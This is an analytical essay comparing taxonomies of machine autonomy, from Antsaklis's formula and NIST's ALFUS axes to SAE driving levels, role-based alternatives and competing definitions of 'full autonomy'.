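L = M_G × M_U

in which M_G measures the goals, by their number, importance and complexity, and M_U measures the uncertainties that the system can handle while achieving them. He leaves out the means, such as smart sensors or AI. He therefore agrees that implementation complexity is not autonomy, but makes difficulty part of the definition.

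He reasons that without uncertainty, nothing would be left to decide during the task. An engineer who knew everything about a machine and its surroundings could program every movement in advance. An airport train comes fairly close to this, since it runs on rails with a clear path and mainly has to deal with variations in passenger flow. A car in a city faces traffic lights, pedestrians, bad weather and drivers who change lanes without warning. If the train and the car have equally demanding goals and both succeed without help, the car has more autonomy by this measure.

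One advantage of multiplying scores rather than adding them is that doubling every uncertainty score doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas in a sum it would give uncertainty more weight. But this helps only if the scores are real measurements with a meaningful zero, and Antsaklis does not provide a general way to make such measurements. He considers comparing systems fairly straightforward when they have the same goals, but more complex when their goals differ.

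The problem with the scores appears when he applies his measure to the driving levels. He gives all six levels a goal score of 10 and spaces the uncertainty scores almost evenly, from 0.1 at Level 0 to 10 at Level 5. He also has a second formula, L = M_G / M_I, where M_I measures the outside intervention the system needs. With this formula, one could instead space the intervention scores almost evenly, from 10 down to 0.1, and both versions look reasonable.

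| Driving level | Autonomy with evenly spaced uncertainties | Autonomy with evenly spaced interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

The levels are in the same order in both columns, but Level 4 has 80% of Level 5's autonomy in one and 5% in the other. Antsaklis notes the difference but doesn't choose between the values. The numbers therefore show only that a Level 4 feature has more autonomy than a Level 3 feature, not how much it has.

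The scores also conflict with Antsaklis's own comparison of trains and cars. They assume that every level has the same goal, to drive as well as a person under any normal road conditions. A Level 4 airport shuttle would get 80 and a Level 3 car in mixed traffic would get 60, even though the shuttle faces far less uncertainty. To apply his definition properly, Antsaklis would have to score each vehicle in its own surroundings rather than the levels.

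### NIST's three axes

The ALFUS framework rates an unmanned system on three axes, each from 0 to 10, and keeps difficulty separate from independence, at least at first. NIST set up a working group in 2003, with members from military and civilian agencies and their contractors, and it had held 17 workshops by the end of 2007. The group first called its central concept "levels of autonomy" and later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability".

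- *Human independence* covers how much of the mission passes without human intervention, how much of the plan the machine makes, and how much work is left for the operator.
- *Mission complexity* covers how many subtasks and vehicles the mission involves, how much planning happens along the way, and how much the machine has to understand about its situation.
- *Environmental complexity* covers terrain, weather, obstacles, radio interference and how quickly conditions change.

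Huang and colleagues describe five points on each axis and leave users to fill in the rest.

| Score | Human independence | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Almost no human interaction | Several teams work together, with all planning in real time | Smallest margin for error, greatest change and risk |
| 7 | Human sets strategic goals and interacts 6–35% of the time | A team works together, with much real-time planning | Highly dynamic, possibly hostile |
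| 4 | Human approves decisions and interacts 36–65% of the time | One vehicle's tasks, with limited real-time planning | Dynamic but simple |
| 1 | Human decides and interacts 66–95% of the time | Tasks for parts of a vehicle | Static and simple |
| 0 | Remote control | Simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static and simple |

The working group also considered calculating environmental complexity directly, by dividing the number of choices open to the robot by the number that would serve its mission. In the middle of a flat field, every direction works, so complexity is 1. If a robot in a ruined building can go 12 ways and only three lead past the rubble, complexity is 12 ÷ 3 = 4. If no choice works, complexity is infinite.

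The calculation misses some kinds of difficulty. On a bridge, the only way forward may also be the right one, so the complexity is 1 even if the bridge is barely wider than the vehicle. The group therefore proposed adding a rating for how tight the passage is, but this would make environmental complexity depend on the vehicle as well as the environment. A small robot can cross a bridge that is too narrow for a large one, but it can be stopped by a ditch that the large one can cross.

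The three-axis version has no separate axis for implementation complexity. The group discussed adding a fourth axis for the "performer", because a faster processor, a better camera or a longer arm can help a robot handle harder missions, but it did not settle the question. With three axes, better hardware raises a robot's scores only if it changes what the robot can do or how much help it needs.

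Huang and colleagues reserve the term "level of autonomy" for the human independence axis and treat the other two axes as context. An ant and an unmanned vehicle could therefore have the same level of autonomy if both act entirely alone, although their missions and surroundings have little in common. By the same definition, a washing machine mid-cycle has a high level of autonomy, despite what the report says about it elsewhere, but it lacks a high score on the other two axes. ALFUS is therefore closer than it first appears to the view that autonomy is only about who decides. The working group later formed a subcommittee on performance measures at the Society of Automotive Engineers (now SAE International).

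### Combining the axes

The two views come apart in practice when someone combines the three scores. Suppose one robot mops an empty hall at night and another searches collapsed buildings while an operator approves its decisions. Both robots and their scores are invented, and equal weights are an assumption. In the order human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity, the averages are

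mopping robot: (9 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 4.33

search robot: (4 + 7 + 7) / 3 = 6

The search robot has the higher average even though its operator has to approve its decisions and, by the ALFUS descriptions, interacts with it for 36–65% of the mission, while the mopping robot needs almost no human involvement. A manager who used the average to plan staffing would therefore hire operators for the mopping robot instead of the search robot.

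The ranking depends on the weights. If human independence has weight w and the other two axes share the rest equally, the mopping robot scores 2 + 7w and the search robot scores 7 − 3w. The scores are equal when w is one half. The mopping robot ranks higher if w is above that, and the search robot does if w is below it.

In NIST's scheme, Huang and colleagues use weighted averages to combine the measurements within each axis. They say that the three axes could also be combined this way, but they consider the resulting single index "probably an over-simplified" one and report that their group generally agrees. They add that the minimum or maximum can suit some cases better than the average. For example, a robot that perceives its surroundings poorly may be unable to perform complex tactics, so its low perception score should limit its tactics score. Until better guidelines exist, they allow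 only weights of zero and one.

Applied to the two robots, these options yield every possible outcome.

| Rule | Mopping robot | Search robot | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three axes | 4.33 | 6 | Search robot |
| Average of independence and either other axis | 5.5 | 5.5 | Tie |
| Independence alone | 9 | 4 | Mopping robot |
| Lowest score | 2 | 4 | Search robot |
| Highest score | 9 | 7 | Mopping robot |

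The working group found that mission and environment overlap, since every mission takes place somewhere, and considered merging them into one axis. If the merged axis took the average of the two scores, the robots would tie at 5.5. The search robot is ahead in the three-axis version only because difficulty counts twice.

Even the arithmetic was unsettled. In an illustration of a scoring tool, Huang and colleagues combine a score of 6, with weight 1, and a score of 8, with weight 1.2, by calculating

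(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

A weighted average normally divides by the sum of the weights, here 2.2, which would give about 7.1. With the tool's method, two scores of 10 would produce 11 on a scale that ends at 10. The report lists whether weights should add up to a fixed number as a question for further investigation.

Huang and colleagues also ask whether designers could trade one axis for another while keeping the same total. In the order used above, their examples are (5, 5, 5), (8, 2, 5) and (6, 7, 2). They leave open whether the total indicates anything useful. A fire department that needed a robot for a complex mission in a safe, open area could use the third design but not the second, although both total 15.

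### Reporting the axes separately

Separate scores let each reader use the axis that matters for their decision. A manager can plan staffing from human independence, while a rescue team checks whether the robot can handle rubble. Huang and colleagues suggest that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the system can do on any axis. Suppose a mission requires (6, 5, 8) and a robot offers (9, 7, 4). The robot's average of 6.67 is higher than the mission's 6.33, but its environment score is four points too low, and its extra independence won't help it through a flooded tunnel.

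Separate scores also make changes easier to interpret. If the mopping robot moves from the empty hall to a busy railway station, its environmental score might rise from 2 to 7. If it gets stuck more often there and has to call for help, its human independence score might fall from 9 to 6. Its average would still rise from 4.33 to (6 + 2 + 7) / 3 = 5. Anyone using the average to measure autonomy would conclude that the robot had become more autonomous, even though it needed more human help.

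The drawback of separate axes is that many systems can no longer be ranked against each other. The mopping robot scores higher on independence and the search robot scores higher on the other two axes, so neither ranks above the other overall. A legislator writing a rule for "highly autonomous" machines has to set a threshold on each axis or decide which axes matter. People may still average the scores into one number, as they may with four-stage profiles.

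Scoring difficulty takes work too, and raters may not agree. The working group had not settled what should count as low, medium or high workload, and wondered whether to count the operator's screens, mouse clicks or time spent looking away. It also had not set scales for several measures of the environment. Human independence is partly easier to score, because an observer can time people's interventions with a stopwatch.

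Describing a task's conditions in words provides much of the benefit of scoring its difficulty. An airport can state who makes each decision on its shuttle and describe the conditions as, for example, "enclosed track, no other traffic". SAE similarly pairs a level with an ODD. The description won't rank the shuttle against a robotaxi, but it will stop a buyer from assuming the shuttle could drive through the city.

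## Driving automation: role categories with numbers attached

The number of an SAE driving level stands for a division of work between a person and a car, not a point on a scale. SAE International assigns the level by asking five questions about what the car does, and the answers determine what is left for the person. The rules described here come from the April 2021 edition, which SAE published jointly with ISO. SAE issued another edition in September 2026, with the plainer short description of Level 3 mentioned earlier. ISO has been revising the 2021 text since 2023, but that text was still its current version in September 2026.

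### Five questions

The questions are about the *dynamic driving task*, SAE's term for what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, such as steering, braking, signaling and deciding when to change lanes.

1. Does the system steer or control the speed? If it does neither, it is at Level 0.
2. Does it do both at once? If not, it is at Level 1.
3. Does it also watch the road and respond to everything that happens there? If not, it is at Level 2.
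4. Does it also perform the fallback? If not, it is at Level 3.
5. Does it work only within an operational design domain? If so, it is at Level 4, and if not, at Level 5.

A feature must provide sustained help to rank above Level 0. Automatic emergency braking is at Level 0 because it acts only for a moment and then leaves the driver to carry on. Ordinary cruise control can hold a set speed for hours, but it is also at Level 0 because it does not respond to other cars.

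The third question is the hardest for engineers. A Level 2 feature must detect some things, such as lane markings and the car ahead, but it cannot recognize or respond to some events. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, gives examples in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). General Motors' Super Cruise steers while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but it is Level 2 because the driver must be ready to act without notice if another car cuts in or something falls off a truck. Her committee never found a correct way to show detection and response in its public chart.

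The answers give the person one of three roles.

| Level | Role of the person in the car | What the person does while the feature is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Drives |
| 1 | Driver | Steers or controls the speed, watches the road and supervises the feature |
| 2 | Driver | Watches the road, supervises the feature and corrects it |
| 3 | Fallback-ready user | Takes over when the car asks or has evidently broken down |
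| 4 and 5 | Passenger | Nothing |

The six levels contain only three roles for the person, and the role changes only between Levels 2 and 3 and between Levels 3 and 4. Below Level 4, the car has to hand over control as soon as the person asks. A Level 4 car may delay the handover, for instance until it has left a fast convoy in which the gaps are too small for a human driver.

People outside the car have matching roles. Suppose a driverless car has to cross a double yellow line to get past a double-parked van. Wendling counts the car as Level 3 if somebody in a control room steers it past with a joystick, and as Level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the car does the driving.

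### What a fallback-ready user has to notice

Level 3 has the least familiar of the three roles, the fallback-ready user. This person does not have to watch the road but must be *receptive*, meaning able to focus on a problem when something alerts them to it. SAE International compares this to noticing a telephone ring without having listened for it.

Some signals that need the user's attention do not come from the car's software. If a front tire bursts, the user should take over on feeling the car pull to one side, even if no alert sounds. The user does not need to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror, because the car can drive without it.

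After the car signals the user to take over, SAE only requires it to keep driving for "at least several seconds". A United Nations regulation gives the user at least 10 seconds, according to Shi's *User-Centered Communication of Automated Driving to Promote Road Safety*. Wendling adds that the car must handle urgent dangers itself, since it cannot safely hand over control during an emergency.

If the user never responds, the car may stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lights. SAE does not count this as a fallback, because the car is only limiting the damage from the user's failure to respond as required.

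### One car, feature by feature

Earlier sections mentioned that one car can have features at several levels. The table applies the five questions to an invented car.

| Feature | What the car does | Where the questions stop | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cruise control | Holds a set speed | It does not respond to traffic | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Keeps its distance from the car ahead | It does not steer | 1 |
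| Highway assistance | Keeps its distance and stays in its lane | It misses some events on the road | 2 |
| Traffic-jam feature | Does all the driving in dense freeway traffic | It needs a person when the traffic clears | 3 |
| Valet parking | Drives off alone, parks and comes back | It works only at certain parking facilities | 4 |

On the way to a shopping center, the owner is the driver on city streets, a fallback-ready user in a traffic jam, and the driver again once the jam clears. At the entrance, the owner gets out and sends the car to park. The label "Level 4 car" would describe only these last few minutes of the trip.

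Features with the same name can be at different levels. "Automated parking" is at Level 1 if the car steers into the space while the driver works the pedals. It is at Level 2 if the car also controls its speed while the owner stands nearby, holding down a button on the key and watching for trouble. If a dog runs behind the car, the owner releases the button and the car stops. SAE calls this owner a remote driver, and would use the same term if the owner held the button in the back seat.

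Specialists confuse the names too. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) puts "lane keeping assistance" at Level 1 and describes it as keeping the car in the center of its lane. SAE uses that name for a brief correction when a car drifts, which is at Level 0, and calls the continuous version lane centering.

### "There are no in-betweens"

SAE doesn't allow fractional levels. As Wendling put it, "There are no in-betweens!" This rule follows from the roles. A Level 3 feature might usually be able to pull over by itself if something fails, but not on a bridge without a shoulder. Since the car might need help on the next bridge, the person in the driver's seat has to remain receptive on every road and can't be partly a passenger. The feature is therefore still Level 3, though a salesperson might call it Level 3.5 or "partial Level 4".

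SAE's insistence that the levels are nominal is harder to defend. The numbers follow the order of the five questions, each of which matters only if the system has passed the ones before. SAE's own account of where the levels came from also implies an order. SAE took most of them from a 2013 report by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), added a sixth, and described distinctions that allow "a step-wise progression through the levels".

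Buyers and sellers often treat a higher SAE level as better, although SAE denies that it is. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues show the suppliers ZF and Mobileye promoting driver assistance as "L2+", and the industry has since started using "L2++". Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the term persists even though SAE prohibits the plus sign. He explains that people use "Level 2+" for features that do more than follow a lane, such as stopping at red lights or turning at intersections.

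Labels such as "Level 2++" give useful information about a car's capability, but SAE's numbers describe roles. The driver of a "Level 2++" car has the same duty as the driver of a plain Level 2 car, which is to supervise all the time. That duty may even be harder to perform in the more capable car. Koopman expects that drivers would stay alert at every stop sign if a feature stopped at only half of them. But if a feature has stopped at 999 signs in a row, hardly anyone will be ready to brake when it runs the thousandth. The plus signs therefore imply that the car needs less supervision just when drivers are most likely to miss its mistakes.

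Wendling was not too worried. She said in 2021 that marketing people play games with names but technical people know the difference, and that a company that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would face lawsuits and complaints from competitors. That risk may deter false claims to Level 3, but it doesn't deter companies from using the label "L2++", which implies more than Level 2 without claiming that the driver may look away.

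Carmakers' retreat from Level 3 in 2026 also shows why a higher number need not mean a better product. heise online's *Driving automation* reports that Level 3 features have narrow limits and fail at night, in bad weather or at higher speeds, and suggests that the industry may stop developing them and go straight to Level 4. A commuter who rarely gets stuck on a freeway in daylight might well get more use from a Level 2 feature that works on most roads. Because SAE's levels describe the driver's role rather than rank quality, a carmaker that drops Level 3 and improves its Level 2 feature changes what the person in the driver's seat has to do without necessarily making a worse product.

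### A level the manufacturer chooses

SAE assigns levels by design intent, so the user of a Level 3 system still counts as fallback-ready while asleep. For the same reason, a prototype robotaxi designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 during road tests, even if a safety driver watches it constantly and takes the wheel when necessary.

This makes the level easy to abuse. According to Koopman, many US states regulate cars at Levels 3, 4 and 5 as autonomous vehicles, but not those at Level 2. A company can therefore put a person in its robotaxi, declare that person responsible for safety, and call the car Level 2. The car might cross the country without anyone touching the controls and still be Level 2, as long as the manufacturer says it intends a human to supervise. Koopman worries that a company could have one person in an office watch ten vehicles and claim Level 2 for all of them. He calls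 this the "Level 2 loophole".

Under SAE's rule about prototypes, a company that plans to remove the safety driver later is building a Level 4 feature now. That should close the loophole, but an outsider can't inspect the plan or confirm it by testing the car. A law that depends on levels therefore binds mainly the companies that are open about what they are building. The levels fail the first of the four tests here, which is whether two raters can agree. Agreement matters most in this case because one of the raters has money at stake.

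Koopman wants regulators to rely on facts that an inspector can check. If a company markets a car as a robotaxi and the car has no driver and no controls inside, he would regulate it as a robotaxi, whatever its declared level. He would do the same for any car whose movement someone can control through a remote connection. In 2023, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues held a workshop with seven experts from European universities, government bodies and vehicle manufacturers, and concluded that policymakers already use levels to explain automation to the public but switch to specific features and requirements when they write the rules. Seven experts can't represent all policymakers, but the practice makes sense.

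### What drivers make of the levels

Drivers mostly come across the levels in news stories, advertisements and showrooms, and are unlikely to find them in the owner's manual. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues looked at manuals for Level 2 systems from several carmakers, including Tesla, Ford, BMW and Nissan, and found that they used brand names instead of the levels. Some brand names suggest more automation than the system provides. The team cites a 2019 count in which four of ten cars had the word "pilot" in the name of a Level 2 feature. It also cites a 2021 study in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when no car on sale in Europe had even a Level 3 feature.

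*Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) reports a July 2018 survey by a team at MIT's AgeLab and Consumer Reports that tested whether people understand the levels. Of the 292 respondents, all licensed car owners who drove regularly, 111 read SAE's six names and definitions, and 181 read the team's plainer alternatives. For each description, they ticked the jobs they would have to do themselves: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, responding in an emergency, or none of these. They earned a point for each box they correctly ticked or left blank, up to five.

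The average was 2.77. Flipping a coin for each box would average 2.5, so reading a definition helped little. People did best at the two ends of the scale, where the human does nearly everything or nothing.

The plainer language did not solve the problem. For each category, the team compared the best of its three alternatives with SAE's version.

| SAE's term | Best alternative | Which one people understood better |
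|---|---|---|
| No Driving Automation | Intervention Technology | SAE's |
| Driver Assistance | Assisted Driving | The alternative |
| Partial Driving Automation | Supervised Driving | No significant difference |
| Conditional Driving Automation | Self-Driving Test Vehicle | The alternative |
| High Driving Automation | Conditional Self-Driving | SAE's |
| Full Driving Automation | Driverless | No significant difference |

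The comparison favored the alternatives because it used the best of three, but the result was still a tie. One of their two wins is also doubtful, because a test vehicle with a professional safety driver is not a Level 3 feature.

The alternatives for Level 4, such as "Part-Time Self-Driving", had the worst scores, between 1.35 and 1.62. The definition described technology that does all the driving in limited conditions, for example only on highways, and the correct answer was that the person does none of the jobs. But the owner of such a car would have to drive it to the highway. Some of the people who lost points may have been thinking about the whole trip, but a level applies to a feature rather than a car, and the scoring covered only the part of the trip when the feature was on.

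The respondents were 62 or 63 years old on average, and many found the survey on a research center's website. Younger drivers might do better, and so might people who can try the feature in a car before answering.

### Naming the roles

Since the six levels contain only three roles, one remedy is to name the roles and drop the numbers. BASt, whose levels SAE had borrowed, has done this in *User communication*, which describes three modes. In *assisted* mode (Levels 1 and 2), the system helps and the driver constantly monitors it. In *automated* mode (Level 3), the system drives and the person may do other things, but has to take over on request. In *autonomous* mode (Levels 4 and 5), everyone aboard is a passenger.

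Shi, who works at BASt, explains what a driving instructor or an advertisement should stress about each mode. Drivers in assisted mode need to hear that they have two new tasks, monitoring the surroundings and supervising the system, which includes correcting it. People in automated mode need to know that when they take over, they should look at the traffic before switching the system off. Shi also warns against publicizing misuse. Psychologists have found that people tend to copy what they believe others do, so a headline about how many drivers treat their cars as self-driving may encourage more drivers to do the same.

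The German transport ministry's expert round table adopted the scheme, and the crash-test organization Euro NCAP and the German motoring association ADAC use it. Shi reports no test of whether drivers understand the three modes better than the six levels. Shi's main point about automated mode is that the person is no longer the driver, but BASt still calls that person a driver on its web page, which suggests that some confusion will remain.

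The AgeLab team also proposed two words, *driving* and *riding*. Seppelt and colleagues argue that levels divide driving into parts that people cannot really separate. At Levels 2 and 3, a person who isn't steering soon scans the road less often and less widely, and so becomes worse at noticing trouble or taking over. The team would therefore say that people are driving whenever the technology requires them to stay engaged. The distinction is easy to remember, but the survey did not test the two words. They also don't quite fit a Level 4 freeway feature, whose user can sleep until the exit but then has to drive home.

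*A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (Koopman, 2021) has five categories and is the only taxonomy here to include jobs other than driving, such as making sure children wear seat belts or dealing with the aftermath of a crash.

| Mode | Who drives | Who keeps the driving safe | Who handles other safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Human | Human | Human |
| Supervised | Vehicle | Human | Human |
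| Automated | Vehicle | Vehicle | Human |
| Autonomous | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Road testing | Vehicle | Trained safety driver | Human |

This is effectively a decision-role table, and it separates cases that SAE groups together. A shuttle with a conductor who looks after the passengers and an empty robotaxi can both be at Level 4, but only the robotaxi has to handle a battery fire by itself. Road testing has its own row because supervising an immature system takes special training. Koopman also limits supervised mode to what ordinary drivers can manage, roughly lane keeping and speed control on highways. He considers a car that makes turns at intersections unsafe for an untrained person to supervise and likely to be a test vehicle. By that standard, customers using many of the features sold as "Level 2+" would be acting as test drivers.

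The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 centers on a legal role, the *user-in-charge*, and doesn't mention SAE's levels. The user-in-charge is a person who sits in a position to drive while a government-authorized feature drives the car. Prosecutors can't charge this person for the way the car drives, but the person remains responsible for matters such as insurance and has to take over in time if the car signals that they must. Some features can operate without a user-in-charge, in which case a licensed operator oversees the trip.

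To qualify as self-driving under the Act, a car must be designed to travel without anyone monitoring it for the purpose of immediate intervention, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. The first condition resembles SAE's design intent. SAE leaves out the second, which requires officials to judge what the car can do. The Act also makes it an offense to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself unmonitored, so British advertising that uses a label like "L2++" might need careful wording.

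The schemes differ most over Level 3, where they give the same person different instructions.

| Scheme | Category | May the person look away from the road? |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Fallback-ready user | Yes, while able to respond to an alert |
| BASt | Automated mode | Yes, while able to respond to a request |
| UK Act | User-in-charge, if the feature is authorized | Yes, while able to respond to a demand |
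| AgeLab | Driving | No |
| Koopman | Supervised | No |

Koopman reads SAE's standard as making the Level 3 user responsible for monitoring the car and taking over without any notice. The 2021 text contradicts him on monitoring, since it states that this user need not supervise the car. He has a point about notice, because a tire can burst without warning. The AgeLab team doubts that people can do what Level 3 requires. Dropping the numbers has not settled whether it's all right for a driver to read a book in a traffic jam, since BASt says yes and Koopman says no.

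### The case against Level 2

Walter Huang, an engineer at Apple, died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if he was not paying attention, despite the car's warnings. *Unsafe At Any Level*, a Communications of the ACM article by researchers who study automation in aviation and the military, rejects that defense and blames SAE's levels of driving automation, whose 2018 edition the US road safety regulator had adopted.

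Their argument starts from how Level 2 divides the work. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the driver the rest, which is mostly watching. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people can't watch a machine for long without losing attention. Drivers who only watch also lose track of the situation and get out of practice, yet they have to act at once in an emergency. Under the standard, drivers must also judge when it is appropriate to use the system, although much of how it works is hidden from them.

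The article compares this to a two-person assignment in which only your teammate gets the instructions. You might have to finish the work at any moment, without warning, and if the team fails, it is entirely your fault.

The researchers argue that crashes like Huang's were foreseeable, given nearly 70 years of research on supervision. This matters legally because a court can hold a designer liable if scientists already knew that leaving out a precaution leads to a certain kind of accident. The researchers add that Sheridan, who helped invent levels of automation, considers the regulator's driving categories a bad fit for their purpose.

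The evidence about supervision is strong. Koopman adds that a drive can go from normal to a fatal crash in a few seconds, while a person whose mind has wandered can need tens of seconds to understand what is happening. Like the power company's supervisor, a Level 2 driver then has a formal veto but too little time to use it.

It is less clear that the levels are to blame. The researchers are right to complain that the level names describe only the automation, but the Level 2 definition they quote lists the driver's duties in detail. People perform those duties badly, and would perform them just as badly if the level were called "assisted mode". A better car would help. Koopman wants cameras that check whether the driver is paying attention, a car that slows down or stops if the driver is not, and features that work only in the conditions they were designed for. SAE requires none of this for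 Level 2. The researchers' best point is therefore that a manufacturer can cite the standard to show that supervising was the driver's job, even though the standard doesn't address whether a person could do that job.

SAE International's answer, according to Wendling, is that the standard is a convention that could have been different but is complete and consistent, and that its critics couldn't have these arguments without its terms. She compares it to a constitution that leaves the details to other documents, including separate SAE guidance on monitoring drivers. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), a report SAE published for the standard's tenth anniversary, makes a similar case. It describes how the standard grew with the field, beginning as shared vocabulary for engineers, then taking in human roles, and later covering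 fleets and remote assistants.

Much of this is persuasive. For example, the distinction between a remote driver and a remote assistant lets a robotaxi company work out exactly which staff it needs, and no rival scheme described here draws it as clearly. Wendling's other defense, that the standard is for engineers and "not really aimed at the general public", is weaker, because the 2021 text lists law, media and public discourse among the fields in which it should be useful. Its intended audience therefore includes the drivers who misread the numbers.

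## What full autonomy means in different taxonomies

Many taxonomies end in a category with a name like "full autonomy" or "full automation", but these names have four different meanings. An airport shuttle is fully autonomous by one definition, while even a car that could drive itself anywhere would not qualify under another.

- *No help needed.* The machine completes a task of defined scope without a person.
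- *No limit on conditions.* The machine can do its task in any conditions, or at least in any that a person could handle.
- *No way to intervene.* Nobody can stop or redirect the machine while it runs.
- *Own goals.* The machine sets or changes its own goals.

A machine can fit one meaning of full autonomy without fitting the others. A land mine operates without help, and nobody can stop the explosion once someone steps on it, but it works only in one spot and for a purpose someone else chose. A car that could drive itself on every road would have no limit on conditions but could still have a lever that stops it.

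### SAE Level 5

A Level 5 feature, like a Level 4 feature, needs no human driver, but it has no operational design domain. SAE International explains that the feature's designers have set no limits on weather, time of day or place. The car can go anywhere in its region of the world where a "typically skilled human driver" could reasonably drive an ordinary car.

Under this benchmark, a Level 5 car may pull over and wait for conditions to improve when a sensible driver would stop driving, for example in a white-out, on a flooded road or on glare ice. It also doesn't have to cross a field, since the levels cover only roads and other places open to public traffic, such as parking areas.

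SAE defines full automation by what an ordinary driver can do because it has people who can't drive in mind. A blind person can use a Level 4 robotaxi only where the service runs, but a Level 5 car could take them wherever a driver could go. SAE therefore considers it wrong to call a slow robotaxi limited to a city center "fully automated", even if nobody on board ever has to drive.

The benchmark is somewhat vague because SAE refers to the car's "region of the world" without saying how large a region is. A typical driver in northern Minnesota commutes on roads that a typical driver in Florida would refuse to use, so two raters could disagree about whether a car that can handle Florida's roads but not Minnesota's meets the benchmark.

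SAE also makes an exception for legal and business limits. A car that can drive on every road in the United States still counts as Level 5 if its manufacturer keeps it out of Canada and Mexico because the law there forbids Level 5 cars or because the manufacturer sees no profit in those markets. Such a restriction does not reflect what the technology can do. SAE notes that Level 5 might be impossible to reach without such exceptions.

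The exception makes Level 5 harder to check, because a map of a company's service area doesn't show whether its cars can't drive elsewhere or the company doesn't want them to.

SAE's driving levels, including Level 5, do not cover the choice of destination. SAE follows a division of driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to travel and by which route. Tactical effort includes choosing a speed or overtaking, and operational effort consists of split-second corrections to steering and braking. The levels cover only tactical and operational effort. Even when a fleet's software picks the destinations, SAE treats the software as serving purposes that a human dispatcher has defined.

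Level 5 also leaves open whether anyone can intervene. A car without a steering wheel may have an emergency lever that passengers can use to make it pull onto the shoulder, if there is one, or stop in its path. SAE mentions such levers but does not require them. Level 5 therefore means only that the car can drive on roads without help and without being limited to certain conditions.

### Why SAE avoids "autonomous"

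SAE calls Level 5 "full driving automation" rather than "full autonomy", partly because people apply "autonomous" to different levels and partly because the word implies self-governance in law.

SAE also avoids the word "autonomous" because its loose use makes it unclear whether a car relies on others for important functions. Researchers in robotics and AI have long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but other people broadened it to mean the same as "automated". SAE holds that a car that needs data from other vehicles or from a control center is "cooperative rather than autonomous". A Level 5 car could need such data, and it would then be fully automated but not autonomous in the older sense.

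SAE also rejects some popular substitutes, such as "unmanned", which could describe either an empty car that drives itself or one that somebody steers remotely.

### The top levels for unmanned systems

People who work on drones and robots still use the word "autonomy." SAE International avoids it for cars, but its *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (2025) covers the autonomy of unmanned systems. The document builds on definitions from NIST, which uses "fully autonomous" for a mode of operation in which a system accomplishes its mission "within a defined scope, without human intervention" while adapting to conditions.

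This is the "no help needed" meaning, and it is less demanding than it may seem. Whoever assigns the mission decides its scope, so a robot that maps one empty corridor can be fully autonomous. The term describes a mode of operation, so the same robot may map the corridor alone and then have an operator steer it up the stairs. NIST's examples of adapting include simple responses such as hovering or stopping until an operator sends further instructions, although a drone that has to wait for them needs help at that point.

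Under NIST's definition, a fully autonomous robot achieves goals assigned by an operator or another system rather than setting its own, although NIST also quotes a dictionary that defines autonomy as being self-governing.

The ALFUS framework has two further top categories. On its reference scale for levels of autonomy, Huang and colleagues call a machine fully autonomous if it does all the sensing, analyzing, communicating, planning, deciding and acting. They require much more for the greatest "contextual autonomous capability", which also takes into account the difficulty of the mission and the environment. Such a machine completes all its missions, including the most complex, adapts to the broadest range of changes, and is capable of "total independence from operator intervention". The corridor robot may be at the top of the first scale while ranking far lower on the second.

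Neither category excludes people, since a machine capable of total independence can still have a supervisor. Huang and colleagues want operators to be able to follow what a fully autonomous machine is doing, because they might otherwise struggle to intervene when necessary.

The top level of Clough's scale for unmanned aircraft, "Fully Autonomous" (level 10), is similarly demanding. An aircraft at this level is aware of everything in the battlespace, coordinates with others as needed, is capable of total independence and needs little guidance. This is a stricter standard than SAE's typically skilled driver, because no human pilot knows everything that is happening in a battle. But the aircraft still needs some guidance, and someone has to give it its job.

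Civil aviation uses a quite different definition. *Autonomous Operations Basics*, guidance from the secretariat of the International Civil Aviation Organization (the United Nations agency for air transport), describes an autonomous unmanned aircraft as one that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". This definition depends on whether a pilot *can* intervene, not whether one needs to. A cheap drone with a preset route and no radio receiver would therefore count as autonomous, while an aircraft at Clough's level 10 would not if its commander could call it back.

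Full automation, the top level in Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy, also leaves the human unable to intervene. At level 10 on the 2000 list by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the computer similarly ignores the human.

### Machines that change their own goals

ISO and the IEC, its sister organization for electrical standards, use the most demanding definition. Their *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an autonomous system as one that can modify "its intended domain of use or goal without external intervention, control or oversight".

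By this definition, a program that answers a company's customer emails is autonomous if it can change its goal or its domain of use without outside involvement. It would change its goal if it decided to stop answering emails and trade shares instead, and its domain of use if it started answering emails for another company. Deciding how to word each reply is not enough.

ISO/IEC uses a different word, "automated", for a system that works without human intervention under specified conditions. The standard separates two ideas that NIST's definition of "fully autonomous" combines. It defines an AI agent as an "automated" entity that senses and responds to its surroundings and acts to achieve its goals, and AI systems in general as serving objectives that people have set. By these definitions, most products that companies now sell as autonomous agents are automated.

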